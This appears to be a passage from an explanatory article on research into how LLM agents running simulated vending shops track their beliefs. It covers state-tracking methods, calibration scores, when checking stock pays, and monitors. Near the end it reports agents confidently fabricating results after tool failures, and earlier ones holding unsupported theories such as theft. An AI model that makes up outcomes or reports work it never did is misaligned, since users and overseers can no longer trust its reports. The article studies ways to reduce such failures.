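Claude 3.5 Haiku's emails to its supplier would probably have set off this alarm. If its only open question was where its goods were, and seven of eight updates brought no progress, then P is 1, S is 7/8 and H is at most 1/8. The software would instruct the agent to stop repeating the useless action and to seek evidence that could settle the question. It would not suggest a specific action, so Haiku would still have had to think of checking the storeroom.

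Luo and colleagues compared their method with giving the agent its full history and with four other ways of managing it. Two of these shorten the history, one organises it by subgoal, and one keeps an audited list of requirements and facts. The table gives success rates for Kimi K3, the model that made 49 impossible restocking requests in AutoVend:

| Tasks | Full history | Best of the other four | Progression of States | Progression of States without the audit |
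|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (134) | 81.3% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Office and data work (525) | 69.7% | 70.9% | 74.3% | 67.4% |
| Software faults (103) | 36.9% | 41.7% | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| Medical diagnosis (604) | 49.2% | 51.8% | 54.8% | 54.5% |

Progression of States also came first on all four sets of tasks with the other two models, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.3. Some of its leads were small. On the household tasks, Kimi K3 solved only three more with it than with the best alternative.

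The audit mattered most in the office work. Without it, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did slightly worse than when they had their full history, so writing beliefs down is not enough without checking them. The comparison doesn't show whether the audit helped by restoring facts the agent had lost, questioning its assumptions or removing claims it had made up.

The office work included a few tasks similar to shopkeeping, such as sending stock alerts and updating an inventory of materials. In the group that contains these tasks, Kimi K3's success rate rose only from 36.6 to 41.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent can know what needs to change and still fail to change it.

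The method also uses many more tokens. On the software faults, Qwen3.7-Plus used about 1.8 million per case, five times as many as with the full history. And the audit can only compare beliefs with evidence the agent already has. It might have shown that nothing supported Claude 3.5 Sonnet's theory of theft, but only a new observation could have disproved the theory.

Singh and colleagues designed Agent-BRACE to preserve uncertainty when an agent summarises its history. One model writes short claims about the world and labels each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses actions from these claims, the goal and the latest observation, without seeing earlier history. Singh and colleagues trained two small models this way on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three kinds.

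The agents won 72.8 and 79.3 per cent of their games on average, against 59.5 and 74.0 per cent for the best alternative methods. When the researchers allowed only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", the averages fell to 68.3 and 65.3 per cent, so degrees of doubt helped the agents, at least in these games. In cooking games, however, the larger model did better when the researchers simply trained it to choose actions than with this method.

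The labels were less successful as probabilities. Singh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the probability that a label stands for, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and an agent that always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Agent-BRACE improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 after 14 steps, which is still worse than 0.25, although the paper describes it as better. The scoring is partly to blame. It treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, but more than half of the claims with that label were true. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95 per cent of the time.

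A shop would need different definitions for the labels. In Agent-BRACE, "almost certain" covers anything the agent observed earlier and has seen no evidence against since. If Haiku never read its arrival email, it could have kept "the storeroom is empty" under that label for weeks, even though a delivery was due. An agent that deals with deliveries needs to become less confident in an old count as time passes.

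### When a check is worth its cost

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, present a method called EnvProbe that decides which beliefs an agent should check and when. Before each action, it gives every belief a priority:

priority = c + d + s + u

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The term c is the belief's importance to the task, and d is how directly the planned action depends on the belief. The term s grows with the time since the last check and reaches its maximum after ten steps, and u is the agent's doubt, calculated as 1 minus its stated confidence. If the belief with the highest priority reaches a set threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget, the agent checks that belief instead of acting, then makes a new plan.

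Suppose an agent is about to load 40 cans. Its belief that they are in storage might score 1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.4, and its belief about the price of crisps 0.5 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.6. The agent would check the storeroom first, even though it is more certain about the cans than about the price. An agent that checks only the beliefs it doubts will miss a phantom delivery when it is confident that the stock has arrived.

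Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, in three small artificial worlds. In one, where the agent had to use tools that depended on each other, 43.1 per cent of its beliefs were correct at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3 per cent when it made checks at regular intervals. In the other two, which involved moving objects and changing routes, the figures were 34.1 and 30.3 per cent.

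More accurate beliefs did not always lead to better work. When Song and Cai left the agent's own doubt out of the score, 48.8 per cent of its beliefs in the tool world were correct, but it completed 8.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 20.5 per cent when doubt was included. Each check used a step that the agent could have spent on the task.

Two details make the gains harder to interpret. In one comparison from the worlds with objects and routes, agents that never checked anything scored 38.7 per cent for correct beliefs, higher than EnvProbe, although the episodes may have been different. In the tool world, where EnvProbe gained most, none of its checks was recorded as correcting a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations of the scorer, but the reason for the gain remains unclear.

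Steps are less scarce in a vending business, and a simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the goods have not arrived, c the cost of checking and L the loss from a failed restock. If the check always prevents the loss, it pays when

p × L > c, or p > c / L

Suppose checking whether the goods have arrived delays restocking by five minutes, while a failed restock leaves the machine empty for a day. If sales are spread evenly over 24 hours, the delay loses 1/288 of a day's sales, so the check is worthwhile if the chance that the goods have not arrived is above about 0.35 per cent. With sales of $30 a day, the check costs about 10 cents in lost sales. Skipping it costs $12.60 on average at the 42 per cent chance of non-arrival in the earlier example.

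The threshold rises if a failed restock does less harm. If the agent tries again an hour later, the check is worthwhile only above 5/60, or about 8 per cent. In AutoVend, where refused requests are free, L can be close to zero. In the 2025 simulation, the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run never recovered from its failed restock, so a check could have saved far more than a day's sales.

The burden of checking therefore does not explain why the 2025 agents skipped it. They must have either been almost certain that the goods were there or not considered that they might be missing. A check also helps only if the agent interprets the result sensibly, and Haiku did not when it found its storeroom empty.

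### Clearer records and error messages

Developers can also change the information an agent receives, most simply by notifying it when stock arrives. Both the 2025 simulation and AutoVend sent such notices, but agents in both still tried to load goods they did not have. Neither team tested how much the notices helped by running the same agents without them.

An order record could also have separate fields for expected and actual delivery, with the second left blank until someone receives the goods. An entry such as "expected: day 6; received: blank" would show the agent that the date was only a forecast. For GPT-5.5's ibuprofen, an entry such as "ordered: 150; received: 103" would have put the two numbers side by side. This proposal is untested. Claudius's new system tracked orders and deliveries, but Anthropic did not measure its effect separately.

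Error messages could explain failures more fully. After a failed restock in the 2025 simulation, for example, the sub-agent could have reported "No cans in storage; 40 in transit, due today". That wording is also untested, and stating a reason may not be enough. In AutoVend, GLM-5.3-Flash repeated its impossible requests although it had a permanent notebook where it could have written a rule to check first. Shi and colleagues suggest testing explicit checks of the business's state and lasting changes to an agent's rules, but have tried neither.

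A second model can help if it compares the agent's claims with the tool results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that between 6 and 26 per cent of runs with a tool failure ended with the agent confidently making something up. Agents recovered correctly more often and fabricated less when a monitor checked their work against the tools' output and told them what to correct. Seymour Cash was also a second model, but its main job was to set targets and approve spending.

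In a shop, such a monitor could catch an agent that reported a stock count it had never made, because there would be no matching tool result. An out-of-date count is harder to catch. If the agent counted 40 cans on day 5 and customers have since bought ten, a claim that there are 40 still matches the tool's output, and the monitor would need a new count to detect the error.
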